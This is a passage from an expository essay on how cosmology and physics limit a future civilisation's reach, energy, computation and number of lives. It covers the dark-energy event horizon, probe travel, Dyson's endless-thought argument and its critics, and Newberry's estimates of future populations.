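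If the universe contained only matter, gravity would keep slowing the expansion, and a(t) would grow as t^(2/3), with t counted from the Big Bang. Writing t₀ for the age of the universe today, light leaving now would by time t have covered

D = 3ct₀[(t/t₀)^(1/3) − 1]

The distance light can cover in such a universe grows without limit. If the universe were 13.8 billion years old, light would cover 16.5 billion light years of the map in about 24 billion years and 41 billion in about 97 billion years, and it would eventually reach any galaxy. More generally, if a(t) grows as tⁿ, the integral is finite only when n is greater than 1, which means that the expansion is speeding up.

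The event horizon therefore depends on dark energy, the name for whatever makes the expansion accelerate. Two teams found the first strong evidence for it in 1998, from exploding stars called supernovas (Quanta Magazine, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*, 2026). In the standard model of cosmology (ΛCDM), the density of dark energy never changes. Matter thins out as space grows, so dark energy comes to dominate and the expansion gradually becomes exponential, with distances doubling every 12 billion years. At that final rate, c/H is about 17.3 billion light years. Matter still makes the expansion a little faster than this, so today's horizon is slightly closer. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) puts it at 16.5 billion light years, and *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion.

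### What lies inside the horizon

Ord calculates that the reachable universe holds about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe. He estimates that they contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The hundredfold range comes from uncertainty about how many small, faint galaxies there are and how many stars a galaxy has. Even the low end is five times the number Bostrom used.

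All those stars shine with about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, by Ord's estimate, or 2 × 10³³ times the power people use now. But starlight is a small part of the energy inside the horizon. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole can give off 5.7% of its mass as energy. A civilisation that could safely feed the same stars into black holes would get at least 57 times as much energy from them. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that collecting it may be impossible. Technology would therefore change the energy supply, even though it could not move the horizon.

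The horizon is also closing in. On the map of present distances it shrinks by about one light year every year, and on average three galaxies a year pass out of reach for good. Ord's percentages for longer delays, applied to 20 billion galaxies, leave these numbers within reach:

| Delay before setting out | Galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| None | 20 billion |
| 1 million years | 19.996 billion |
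| 100 million years | 19.6 billion |
| 1 billion years | 16 billion |
| 10 billion years | 4 billion |
| 150 billion years | 55, the members of our Local Group |

Each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach, which is a huge loss in absolute terms but only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable total. Ord concludes that a delay of millions of years would be worthwhile if it made travel noticeably faster or safer. A ship that is 1% faster can reach about 3% more volume, which would make up for a delay of roughly 170 million years.

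Even at the speed of light, settlers would need 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies and 100 billion to reach 99%. Anyone who travels more than halfway to the horizon can never come back or send a message home, so settlers in only about 2 billion galaxies could ever report to Earth. After some 150 billion years, each group of galaxies would be isolated from the others. A population estimate for the reachable universe therefore adds up many separate societies, most of which could never meet.

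### Travelling below the speed of light

A spacecraft that kept up a constant fraction F of the speed of light could go F times as far as light, and so reach F³ of the volume that light can reach. At 10% of light speed, that is a thousandth. But a coasting craft slows down, because the expansion of space reduces its momentum relative to the galaxies it passes. By the time the expansion has doubled distances, a craft launched at 99% of light speed has slowed to 96%, and one launched at 50% has slowed to 28%.

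Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how far coasting probes would get. Converted to light years and set beside Ord's rule for craft that keep up their speed, their results are:

| Launch speed | Reach at constant speed (billion light years) | Reach when coasting (billion light years) | Galaxies reached when coasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 8.3 | 4.0 | 116 million |
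| 80% | 13.2 | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% | 16.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 billion |

Because the probes coast, the fastest would reach 36 times as many galaxies as the slowest, compared with about eight times if volume followed the cube of speed. Armstrong and Sandberg's counts are also lower than Ord's because they included only bright galaxies, which are less than half as common as the galaxies he counted. Bostrom's star numbers in *Superintelligence* match their counts if each galaxy has about 50 billion stars.

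Armstrong and Sandberg asked whether one solar system had enough resources to send a probe to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would carry a machine that lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself. They assumed that this machine would weigh 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. Their upper bound was 500 tonnes, taken from a detailed 1980 design.

Launchers in the Solar System, such as magnetic guns or lasers, would accelerate the probe, so it would need fuel only to stop. The fuel needed rises exponentially with speed. Stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light takes a fission rocket of 31 tonnes, and from 80% it takes one of 32 million tonnes. From 99%, a fission rocket would have to weigh more than Jupiter. The researchers therefore chose fission for 50%, fusion for 80%, and antimatter for 99%.

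Power would come from solar collectors made out of the planet Mercury. Machines would use power from the first collectors to mine material for more, and could take the whole planet apart this way in 31 years. Launching a pair of fusion probes at each galaxy would take six hours of the collectors' output, and the other probe designs would take less. With 500-tonne payloads, the launches would take 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the journeys.

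No one has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, stored kilograms of antimatter, or made anything that still works after a billion years. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge this and claim only that known physics allows these technologies. They name their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the weakest. A dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe travelling at 99% of light speed with the energy of a grenade. They estimated that 31 probes would have to set out for one to reach the furthest galaxies, and rounded this up to 40.

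The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. Ten times as much dust would raise it from 31 to more than 700 trillion, and Armstrong and Sandberg feared that travel beyond the Local Group would then become problematic. But by their formula, even with that much dust, a galaxy a billion light years away would need only about 13 probes, and settlers could go on from there in stages. The stops would take time, though, which would put some of the furthest galaxies out of reach.

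### Whether dark energy will last

The horizon at 16.5 billion light years assumes that dark energy never weakens, and since 2024 astronomers have had some evidence that it does.

Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. Ordinary matter has a w of 0, and the constant dark energy of the standard model has a w of −1. When a substance with a constant w above −1 dominates the universe, a(t) grows as t^(2/(3(1+w))). This exponent is greater than 1 only if w is below −1/3, so that is the value at which the horizon disappears. With today's mix of matter and dark energy, and w fixed from now on, the integral gives the following reach:

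| Value of w | Furthest reach | Volume compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16.5 billion light years | 1 |
| −0.82 | 23 billion | 2.6 |
| −0.5 | 67 billion | 68 |
| −1/3 or higher | no limit | no limit |

If w stayed below −1, the expansion would speed up until it tore apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms, an ending cosmologists call the Big Rip.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies in three dimensions. Because of sound waves in the hot gas of the early universe, pairs of galaxies are slightly more likely to be about 500 million light years apart. Astronomers use this distance as a ruler to measure how fast space has expanded at different times. Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) published measurements from the second data release in *DESI DR2 Results II*. The measurements fitted the standard model on their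 own, but not when combined with data on supernovas and the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe.

Physicists measure such a mismatch in sigma, the number of standard deviations between data and theory. According to West Hawaii Today's *‘More than a hint’ that dark energy isn’t what astronomers thought* (2025), the mismatch was at most 4.2 sigma, or about a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fluke. Physicists usually claim a discovery only at 5 sigma, or 1 in 3.5 million. The data implied that acceleration began earlier than the standard model predicts and is now weaker.

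Results from 2026 mostly agree but are no stronger. The Dark Energy Survey, a separate project that used a telescope in Chile, combined its own measurements of supernovas, the sound-wave ruler, and how galaxies cluster and bend light. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2.2 sigma difference from constant dark energy using these data alone. Adding DESI's data and the microwave background raises this to 3.0 sigma. If dark energy were constant, a difference at least that large would occur by chance roughly 1 time in 370. Leaving out each kind of data in turn gave results from 2.3 to 3.2 sigma, and the best fit always had dark energy weakening today.

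In September, Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reported that a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovas also suggests that dark energy is changing. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) notes that DESI's earlier measurements of the full pattern of galaxy clustering had also favoured changing dark energy when combined with supernova and microwave background data. These findings share much of their data, so together they do not amount to a discovery. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans nevertheless told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she was "very convinced" the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

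There are several reasons for doubt:

- Supernovas work as distance markers only if astronomers have calibrated their brightness correctly. The 4.2 sigma of 2025 relied on the Dark Energy Survey's supernovas. After the team recalibrated them, the same combination gave 3.2. Abbott and colleagues got 2.6 sigma with no supernovas at all, so calibration cannot explain the whole effect.
- The best fit has w below −1 in the past and above it now. The simplest theories of changing dark energy, which use a single new field, cannot cross that line. Crossing it would take something more complicated, such as a force between dark energy and dark matter, or a change to the theory of gravity.
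- The data sets disagree with each other even without changing dark energy. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) puts the difference between the survey's combined data and the microwave background at 2.8 sigma. Abbott and colleagues found that letting dark energy vary does not reduce the disagreement about how clumped matter is, so something else may be wrong.

Astronomy's *Dark Energy Survey releases Year 6 results* reports that the survey's results align most closely with the standard model, while Quanta Magazine reports that the final results do not quite fit it. Both descriptions are reasonable for a mismatch of 2 to 3 sigma.

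Suppose that dark energy really is weakening. Abbott and colleagues describe it with a straight line,

w(a) = −0.82 − 0.63(1 − a)

where a is the scale factor. On this line, w passed −1 about 4 billion years ago and will reach −1/3 about 10 billion years from now, when distances are 1.8 times what they are today. If the line held after that, dark energy would fade away, matter would slow the expansion for ever, and there would be no event horizon.

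A line fitted to past data is weak support for that conclusion. Cosmologists chose this form because it is simple, and other curves that fit the same data could level off at −0.8, which would keep a horizon, or return to −1. Pearl's and von Foerster's population forecasts also failed because they extended curves fitted to past data. Telescopes show only the past, so more observations will not settle what w will be in 50 billion years unless physicists also learn what dark energy is. Schilling mentions a remote possibility, slightly supported by some of the new data, that the expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse in a Big Crunch, which would limit how long a civilisation could last.

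People have raised limits on food and could raise the limit on heat, but they cannot push the event horizon outwards. The evidence that the horizon exists could change, but Ord doubts that a civilisation would get unlimited resources even without a horizon. Most matter may have decayed into scattered particles by the time travellers reached the furthest galaxies, and collecting the particles might take more energy than they would yield.

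### The light-speed limit on growth

The speed of light would limit a civilisation's growth long before it came near the event horizon. In t years a civilisation can spread at most t light years from its origin, so the volume it can use grows at most as the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually overtakes.

If a civilisation occupies a sphere with a radius of X light years that grows by one light year a year, the sphere's volume grows by a fraction 3/X each year. Energy use therefore cannot keep growing at a rate r once X reaches 3/r. At 1% a year, that is 300 light years, a tiny part of a galaxy about 100,000 light years across.

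Nachtrieb and Smith calculated when this would happen, starting from today's energy use and assuming that stars are as common everywhere as they are near the Sun. The time is k ÷ r, where k depends only weakly on the growth rate. Their values of k give these dates, counted in years from now:

| Growth in energy use | Demand equals the Sun's whole output | Light speed stops the growth | Radius at that point |
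|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 3,060 years | 4,360 years | 300 light years |
| 1.5% a year | 2,040 years | 2,830 years | 200 light years |
| 3% a year | 1,020 years | 1,340 years | 100 light years |
| 15% a year | 204 years | 237 years | 20 light years |

The last rate is the recent growth of AI's electricity demand. At 1%, energy use would have grown 9 × 10¹⁸-fold when it hit the limit, enough for about 7 × 10²⁸ people at today's use per person. For rates much below 1%, the formula overstates how long growth could continue at that rate, because the Milky Way's disc is only about 1,000 light years thick and a larger sphere takes in mostly empty space above and below it.

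The size of the reachable universe makes little difference to when exponential growth must end. If all its starlight were already available, energy use growing at 1% a year would need all of it after only 7,700 years, whereas light would take 30 billion years to reach just half of the galaxies. After exponential growth ended, a civilisation could go on expanding, but ever more slowly in proportion to its size. With a radius of 3,000 light years it could grow by at most 0.1% a year, and with a radius of 3 billion light years, by at most one part in a billion.

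Population could grow faster than energy use for a while if the energy needed per person kept falling, as it might for digital persons. But to sustain exponential population growth, that need would have to keep falling exponentially, which could not continue for ever unless a person could get by on almost no energy. For ordinary purposes, the conclusion that exponential growth must end is firm, because it depends only on the speed of light and on space having three dimensions, not on rocket design or on anything cosmologists still dispute, such as dark energy.

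### Galaxies that others may have claimed

All these figures assume that no other civilisation is using the galaxies. Bostrom limited his 2003 estimate to one supercluster partly to avoid this assumption, but his later figures, and those of Ord and of Armstrong and Sandberg, count everything in reach as available.

If another civilisation set out today, at the same speed as ours, from a galaxy at the edge of our reachable universe, the two would meet half way, and the other would take about 16% of the galaxies we could have reached. If it started from a neighbouring galaxy, it would take half. If civilisations arose at about the same time throughout space, one to every billion galaxies, each would end up with about a billion galaxies, a twentieth of what the event horizon allows. Each civilisation's expansion would then be limited by its neighbours. Ord points out that neighbours would limit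 expansion even if there were no horizon, because an endless universe would contain endless competitors.

There is some evidence that the nearby galaxies are unoccupied. Armstrong and Sandberg reversed their calculation to estimate how many galaxies could have sent probes that would have reached Earth by now. Probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from 2.6 million galaxies, and probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light could have come from 388 million. No probes seem to have arrived, so either no civilisation in those galaxies launched any or they are here but hidden, which the researchers think would be fairly easy.

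But 388 million is only about 5% of the bright galaxies within reach. Astronomers can see much further, yet they would get little warning of a fast-moving civilisation. One that spreads at half the speed of light appears from Earth to approach at the speed of light, because its light has only a short head start. One that spreads at nearly the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as astronomers could see it. An empty-looking sky is therefore much stronger evidence against slow-spreading civilisations than against fast ones.

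## Limits on the total amount of computation

The number of galaxies within reach may be finite, but the number of lives over all future time might still be infinite. A fixed store of energy can last for ever if people use half of it in one age, a quarter in the next, an eighth after that, and so on. The question is whether these ever smaller amounts could continue to sustain life. Physicists have mostly treated this as a question about computation, since thinking is the part of life that might continue without a warm body.

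### Dyson's case for endless thought

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Time without end* (1979) that a civilisation could think for ever on a finite amount of energy. He assumed that the universe will expand for ever without speeding up, so that it keeps getting colder. He also assumed that consciousness depends on how a brain's parts are organised, not on what they are made of, so people could move into something that works in the cold, perhaps a cloud of electrically charged dust. If consciousness needs flesh and blood, people will always need warmth and their energy will run out.

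Dyson then proposed a scaling rule, under which a creature copied into a form adapted to half the temperature would have the same experiences at half the speed. Each moment of thought would discard the same number of bits, but the heat released per bit falls in proportion to the temperature T, and so does the pace of thought. The power needed therefore falls as T². Dyson estimated that a human, who gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvin and has roughly one moment of consciousness a second, discards 10²³ bits per moment.

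A civilisation whose temperature T fell in proportion to 1/t^(3/4), where t is the age of the universe, would have infinitely many moments of thought and use a finite amount of energy, provided it could get rid of its waste heat. Dyson showed that the power a given amount of matter can radiate falls as T³ at low temperatures, while the rate at which thinking produces heat falls only as T². Below some temperature, the civilisation would produce more heat than it could radiate and would warm up again.

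His solution was hibernation. The civilisation would sleep for part of the time while its radiators went on shedding heat. Dyson let both the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake fall as 1/t^(3/8). The pace of thought, averaged over waking and sleeping, then falls as 1/t^(3/4), and the total amount of thought grows for ever as t^(1/4). Power falls as 1/t^(9/8), which adds up to a finite total. Starting today at 300 kelvin and fully awake, the schedule looks like this:

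| Age of the universe | Temperature | Time awake | Thought since today, in years at today's pace | Share of all the energy spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 billion years | 106 K | 35% | 55 billion | 29% |
| 3.5 trillion years | 38 K | 13% | 166 billion | 50% |
| 900 trillion years | 4.7 K | 1.6% | 830 billion | 75% |
| 6 × 10¹⁹ years | 0.07 K | 0.02% | 14 trillion | 94% |

Dyson estimated that a society as complex as the humanity of the 1970s could survive for all eternity on about as much energy as the Sun gives out in eight hours. The same society would use that much energy in only 110 billion years at today's pace.

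Dyson also wanted his immortals to have a growing memory, since he thought living forever was hardly worthwhile if they eventually had to erase the memory of their origins. A fixed number of atoms can hold only a limited number of digital bits, but a continuous quantity, such as the angle between two stars, has no such limit in principle. As the stars move apart, astronomers could measure the angle to more and more digits, so a record stored in it could grow as the logarithm of time.

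### A lowest possible temperature

In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which Dyson had not allowed for. Two years later Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, physicists at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, answered him. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argued that if dark energy stays constant, the universe has a lowest temperature. An event horizon gives off faint heat radiation, much as Stephen Hawking calculated for black holes, and its temperature is

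T = ħH ÷ 2πk

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, k is Boltzmann's constant, and H is the rate of expansion. With constant dark energy H settles at a fixed value, and T settles at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Anything colder would need a refrigerator, which takes more energy than it saves. Once people reach that temperature, each moment of thought has a fixed price, and a finite store of energy buys a finite number of moments.

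Krauss and Starkman also claimed that Dyson's plan fails in any universe that expands for ever. A hibernating society needs an alarm clock, which uses power and, if made of a finite number of particles, must eventually break while nobody is awake to mend it. Their deeper objection is that, under quantum mechanics, a finite object of fixed size has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. When the temperature falls far below that gap, the object can no longer absorb or emit energy, so it can store information but not process it.

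In *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001), Dyson accepted this last argument for digital life, which stores information in separate states, but rejected it for analog life, which uses continuous quantities. His dust cloud would spread out as it cooled, and the number of quantum states available to each grain would grow with the cloud, so energy gaps would never freeze it. This answers the argument about energy gaps, but the cloud would still be no colder than the horizon's radiation and could not spread past the horizon. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson had accepted by 2004 that his scenario fails if the expansion keeps accelerating.

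Much therefore depends on how dark energy behaves. Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, considered dark energy with a constant w slightly above −1. The expansion still accelerates, but H falls as 1/t, and the horizon's temperature falls with it. This is faster than Dyson's schedule requires, so hibernation works again. Any constant w above −1 is enough, however close. If dark energy is weakening, as some data since 2024 suggest, and w settles above −1, the universe has no lowest temperature. The event horizon would still exist, however, unless the expansion eventually stopped accelerating.

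Even on Freese and Kinney's account, a society in an accelerating universe can gather only a finite amount of matter, so its memory is finite however long it thinks. They concluded that life might be immortal although "any individual is doomed to mortality". They did not address the alarm clock problem, which remains a good objection in every model of the universe, because a plan that depends on a machine working infinitely many times works only if the chance of failure shrinks fast enough with each cycle.

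### Energy divided by the price of a bit

For constant dark energy, the limit can be calculated. In 2004 Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, divided the energy a society could ever collect by the Landauer limit at the lowest temperature:

I = E ÷ (kT ln 2)

To find E, they imagined machines that leave home at nearly the speed of light, turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it back. In a universe that expands exponentially, light that has to come back can start from no more than half the distance to the event horizon, which leaves an eighth of the volume. The returning radiation also loses energy as space stretches. Radiation sent from a distance x, measured as a fraction of the distance to the horizon, arrives with (1 − 2x) ÷ (1 − x) of its energy. Krauss and Starkman put the average loss at another factor of eight, so that only 1/64 of the energy inside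 the horizon gets home. That is 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. At 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, erasing a bit takes 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, and the division gives

I = 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits

The factor for the loss looks too severe. Averaging the paper's formula over the volume gives a loss factor of a little under three, which would nearly triple the result. The paper also estimates that allowing for the matter in today's universe, which makes the expansion less than purely exponential, would double it. Together these changes bring the bound to a little under 10¹²¹. This correction is small, and the main uncertainty in the bound is whether dark energy is constant.

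A more important restriction for counting lives is that the bound covers only what one society can process in one place. Krauss and Starkman also considered computers that work wherever the matter is and send their results home. They got about a sixth as many bits, because each computer must report before it passes out of contact. But people in a distant galaxy count towards total lives whether or not they report to anyone. If every society used the matter around it, the energy would be 64 times as great, and the total would be about 9 × 10¹²¹ bits.

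In 2001, Ćirković and Radujkov made the same division in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, for a civilisation that computes soon, at the sky's present temperature of 2.7 kelvin. They allowed only ordinary matter and got 7 × 10⁶⁹ bits for each solar mass turned entirely into energy. The bound of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ times larger, because it uses more matter (a factor of 2 × 10²⁰) and a lower temperature (a factor of 10³⁰). They only sketched the case of the far future, but noted that the lowest temperature rules out Dyson's hope of an infinite total.

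The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated limits on the speed and memory of computers. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, he used a theorem of quantum mechanics that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E ÷ πħ operations a second. A one-kilogram computer could therefore perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, if all its mass were available as energy. Its entropy would limit its memory to about 10³¹ bits if it filled a litre. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied the same limits to the observable universe and found that it can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang.

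Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ matches Krauss and Starkman's because, apart from ordinary numerical factors, each is the square of the ratio of a cosmic time to the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Lloyd used the age of the universe and Krauss and Starkman used 1/H, and today the two are almost equal. However, Lloyd counted operations, which need energy but do not have to use it up, while Krauss and Starkman assumed that computing uses up energy at the Landauer limit for every bit.

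### Waiting for the cold

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that astronomers may see no other civilisations because old ones have gathered their resources and gone dormant until the universe is colder, when a joule could power 10³⁰ times as much computation. This is called aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot season. The background radiation will fall to the horizon's temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. By the paper's estimate, the mass-energy of the Earth alone would then power more computation than that of the whole observable universe would today.

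The full gain is out of reach, because a working civilisation warms itself. Sandberg and colleagues considered one that fills a supercluster with a radius of 50 megaparsecs, about 160 million light years, and uses all its ordinary matter as fuel. That is roughly 1.8 × 10⁶² joules. Dividing it by the Landauer limit at different working temperatures gives:

| Working temperature | Bits erased | Gain over working at 2.7 K |
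|---|---|---|
| 2.7 K | 7 × 10⁸⁴ | 1 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ K, to finish within 10³³ years | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 2 × 10⁹³ | 270 million |
| 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 7 × 10¹¹⁴ | 10³⁰ |

For the 10³³-year case, Sandberg and colleagues give 10⁸⁰ erasures, but the table uses the figure implied by their stated energy and temperature. In the coldest case, the civilisation would have to wait 100 quadrillion years after erasing each bit for the heat to leave. They considered 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, because below that temperature the main source of errors is quantum tunnelling, which cooling does not reduce. At 10⁻⁸ kelvin, waiting increases the possible computation by a factor of 270 million, and the fuel lasts for 6 × 10⁴⁴ years. This requires protons to last as long, and physicists know only that they survive for at least about 10³⁴ years.

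Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, objected that there is no reason to wait for the universe to cool. Erasing a bit uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. One bit of negentropy erases one bit, whatever the background temperature. People can put the waste into any object that is not yet in equilibrium, whereas Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that it must go into the background radiation.

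For example, if one kilogram of water is at 87°C and another is at 7°C, an ideal engine running between them can erase about 7 × 10²⁴ random bits before both reach 47°C. The water's total energy does not change, no heat goes into space, and the number of bits would be the same in a trillion years. The present universe has many such temperature differences, and the largest are between hot stars and cold space.

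Waiting helps a civilisation only once it has brought all the matter it can reach to a single temperature. It can then run engines between that matter and the sky, and the number of bits it can erase rises as the sky cools, in inverse proportion to the sky's temperature. Even then, Bennett and colleagues pointed out, it could build a large box, trap some background radiation while the sky was still fairly warm, and put entropy into the trapped radiation. They cautioned that their model leaves out much, including how slowly objects exchange heat with the sky as its radiation thins out.

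Their argument about timing is convincing, but it does not lower the total amount of computation possible. They agree that a cold sky multiplies the computation that matter can do at the end, and dispute only that computing earlier must use up that final reserve. A civilisation could therefore support a large population now without giving up many future lives, so long as it controlled its waste heat.

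### Computing without erasing

All these totals assume that computing erases information, as it usually does. An ordinary AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and nobody can tell which from the output. The gate has lost information, and the Landauer limit sets the minimum energy dissipated as a result.

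A reversible gate's inputs can be recovered from its outputs. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Running the gate again restores the original three bits. In 1973 Charles Bennett, who later co-wrote the objection to aestivation, showed that a computer can do any calculation reversibly. It saves every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs its steps in reverse to return the memory to its starting state. In principle, only the copying uses energy.

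In practice, computation still uses up resources in three ways. Storing new answers requires a supply of blank memory. A computer running at a finite speed loses some energy to a kind of friction, though it loses less when each step takes longer. Heat and quantum tunnelling also flip bits at random, and correcting an error means erasing the record of it, which takes energy. Engineers could reduce all three, but not eliminate them, by running large, heavy components slowly.

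A reversible computer is subject to Lloyd's limit on speed instead of Krauss and Starkman's limit on energy. A computer made from all the 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules and running at Lloyd's maximum rate would perform 2 × 10¹⁰¹ operations a second and pass 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ operations after about 200 billion years. No imaginable machine could do this, but the example shows that 10¹²⁰ is not a limit on the number of operations as such.

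Finite memory still prevents an endless supply of new thoughts. A computer with n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. If nothing enters from outside, each state determines the next, so after at most 2ⁿ steps the machine must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. Avoiding repetition requires new information, which needs blank memory. Once the memory is full, making room means erasing, which uses energy, so a system with a finite energy supply must eventually stop or repeat itself. Krauss and Starkman do not count such "eternal reshuffling of the same data" as life.

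The argument is sound, but the limit it sets is very high. A memory of only 400 bits has 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ states, more than the number of bits in their bound. Sandberg and colleagues thought that the matter of a supercluster could store about 10⁶⁹ bits. Errors would stop a machine of that size long before it had to repeat itself, because each correction uses some of the remaining energy.

### From bits to lives

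A limit on bits limits the number of lives only if each life needs some minimum number of bits. Krauss and Starkman made this point but did not determine the minimum. Dyson's estimate for a human body is 3 × 10³² bits over a century, so 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits would be enough for 4 × 10⁸⁷ lives. Bostrom's figure for emulating a brain gives 4 × 10⁹² lives if every operation erases one bit. If a person needs to erase only the two bits a second that people seem to retain in memory, the total is 2 × 10¹¹⁰ lives.

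These totals are far above Bostrom's 10⁵⁸, even where each person is assumed to need the same amount of computation. Nearly all of the difference comes from computing at 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin instead of at room temperature, which multiplies the total by 10³². The rest comes from using the whole mass of galaxies instead of starlight alone.

Reversible computing undermines even the argument that there can be no more than 10¹²⁰ lives at one place because each life needs at least one bit, whatever a person turns out to be. A machine could run a person's whole life, keep no record of it, and then run the program backwards to clear the memory. It would have erased nothing except in correcting errors, and could then run someone else's life in the same memory. Krauss and Starkman would reply that a conscious being has to observe its surroundings and forget unimportant things, both of which erase information.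 This is true of any being that lives in an open-ended world, but less clearly true of one in a simulated world that runs from a fixed starting point, because the computer can undo everything that happens there.

The calculation that gives 10¹²⁰ limits the number of lives only if each life requires erasing at least a certain amount of information, and nobody knows what that amount is.

### The chance that the physics is wrong

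The bound also depends on physics that may be mistaken. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg examined calculations that give an event a tiny probability, such as the chance that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth. The calculation holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Writing X for the event and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

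P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a theory gives an event a one-in-a-billion chance, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the theory is wrong, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that the event would happen if it were. The chance that the theory is wrong and the event happens is then one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the theory's figure. When a theory gives a very small probability, the chance of a mistake in the theory usually matters more than the probability it gives.

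The same reasoning applies to a ceiling on computation. If dark energy is constant and the other assumptions hold, the chance that a society could process 10¹³⁰ bits in one place is practically zero. But if there is a 10% chance that dark energy is not constant, and a 10% chance that people could exploit that if so, the overall chance is 1%. These odds are only illustrative, though any that made the total negligible would be hard to defend.

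Such theories have failed before. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the flow of heat through rock that the Earth had solidified between 20 and 400 million years ago. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. His arithmetic was sound, but he did not know about radioactivity and assumed that the Earth's interior was solid and still. The answer to Dyson's question has changed more quickly. The known physics seemed to allow endless thought in 1979 but to forbid it by 2000. Two years later Freese and Kinney showed that a tiny change in w would allow it again, and astronomers are now debating whether w has changed. Dyson admitted in 1979 that he could not, even in principle, offer experimental evidence that the physics relevant to the remote future was already known.

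The bound depends on the second law of thermodynamics, the speed of light as a limit, and constant dark energy, of which the third is the most doubtful. Nobody has found an exception to the first two in more than a century of searching, whereas the evidence for the third is less than 30 years old and already disputed. Krauss and Starkman also named other loopholes, such as creating new universes and passing information into them, but called these vastly more speculative.

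The true limit could also be lower than estimated. Krauss and Starkman found that if w stays below −1, the limit is much lower, because the horizon's temperature rises with time and people would do better to compute early. If protons decay, the matter in any computer will disappear, and a civilisation that had saved its fuel to run for 10⁴⁴ years would lose most of it.

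## Newberry's scenarios for the number of future lives

Energy and computation limit how many future lives are possible, but the actual number also depends on how long people survive, how far they spread and how many children they have. In a 2021 report for the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, Toby Newberry tried to estimate the expected number of future lives, which is the average of all the possible totals, each weighted by its probability. Bostrom's figures of 10³⁵ biological and 10⁵⁸ digital lives are instead counts of possible lives.

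Newberry divided the future into four scenarios, in which people stay on Earth, fill the Solar System, fill the Milky Way or fill the reachable universe. He estimated the number of lives in each, with and without digital persons, by multiplying the number of centuries by the number of lives per century. His totals run from 10¹³ to 10⁵⁴, and he put the expected number at about 10³⁰. He warned that the report was "still a working draft, and likely contains errors", and it does contain some, which readers can find because he set out his steps.

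### From Earth to the reachable universe

For the Earth scenario, Newberry started with natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and two colleagues calculated in 2019 that our species would have been very unlikely to survive its first 200,000 years or so if nature had more than a 1-in-14,000 chance of killing it off each year. They thought the yearly chance was probably below 1 in 87,000, which would give people at least another 87,000 years on average. The fossil record suggests a longer future, since an average hominin species lasts about 970,000 years, a mammal species lasts 1 to 10 million, and mass extinctions are 30 to 100 million years apart.

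Newberry settled on 1 million years, or 10,000 centuries. He took a population of 11 billion from the United Nations' projection for 2100 and let each life last a century:

10⁴ centuries × 1.1 × 10¹⁰ lives per century = 1.1 × 10¹⁴ lives

Using 87,000 years instead gives his lowest total, 10¹³.

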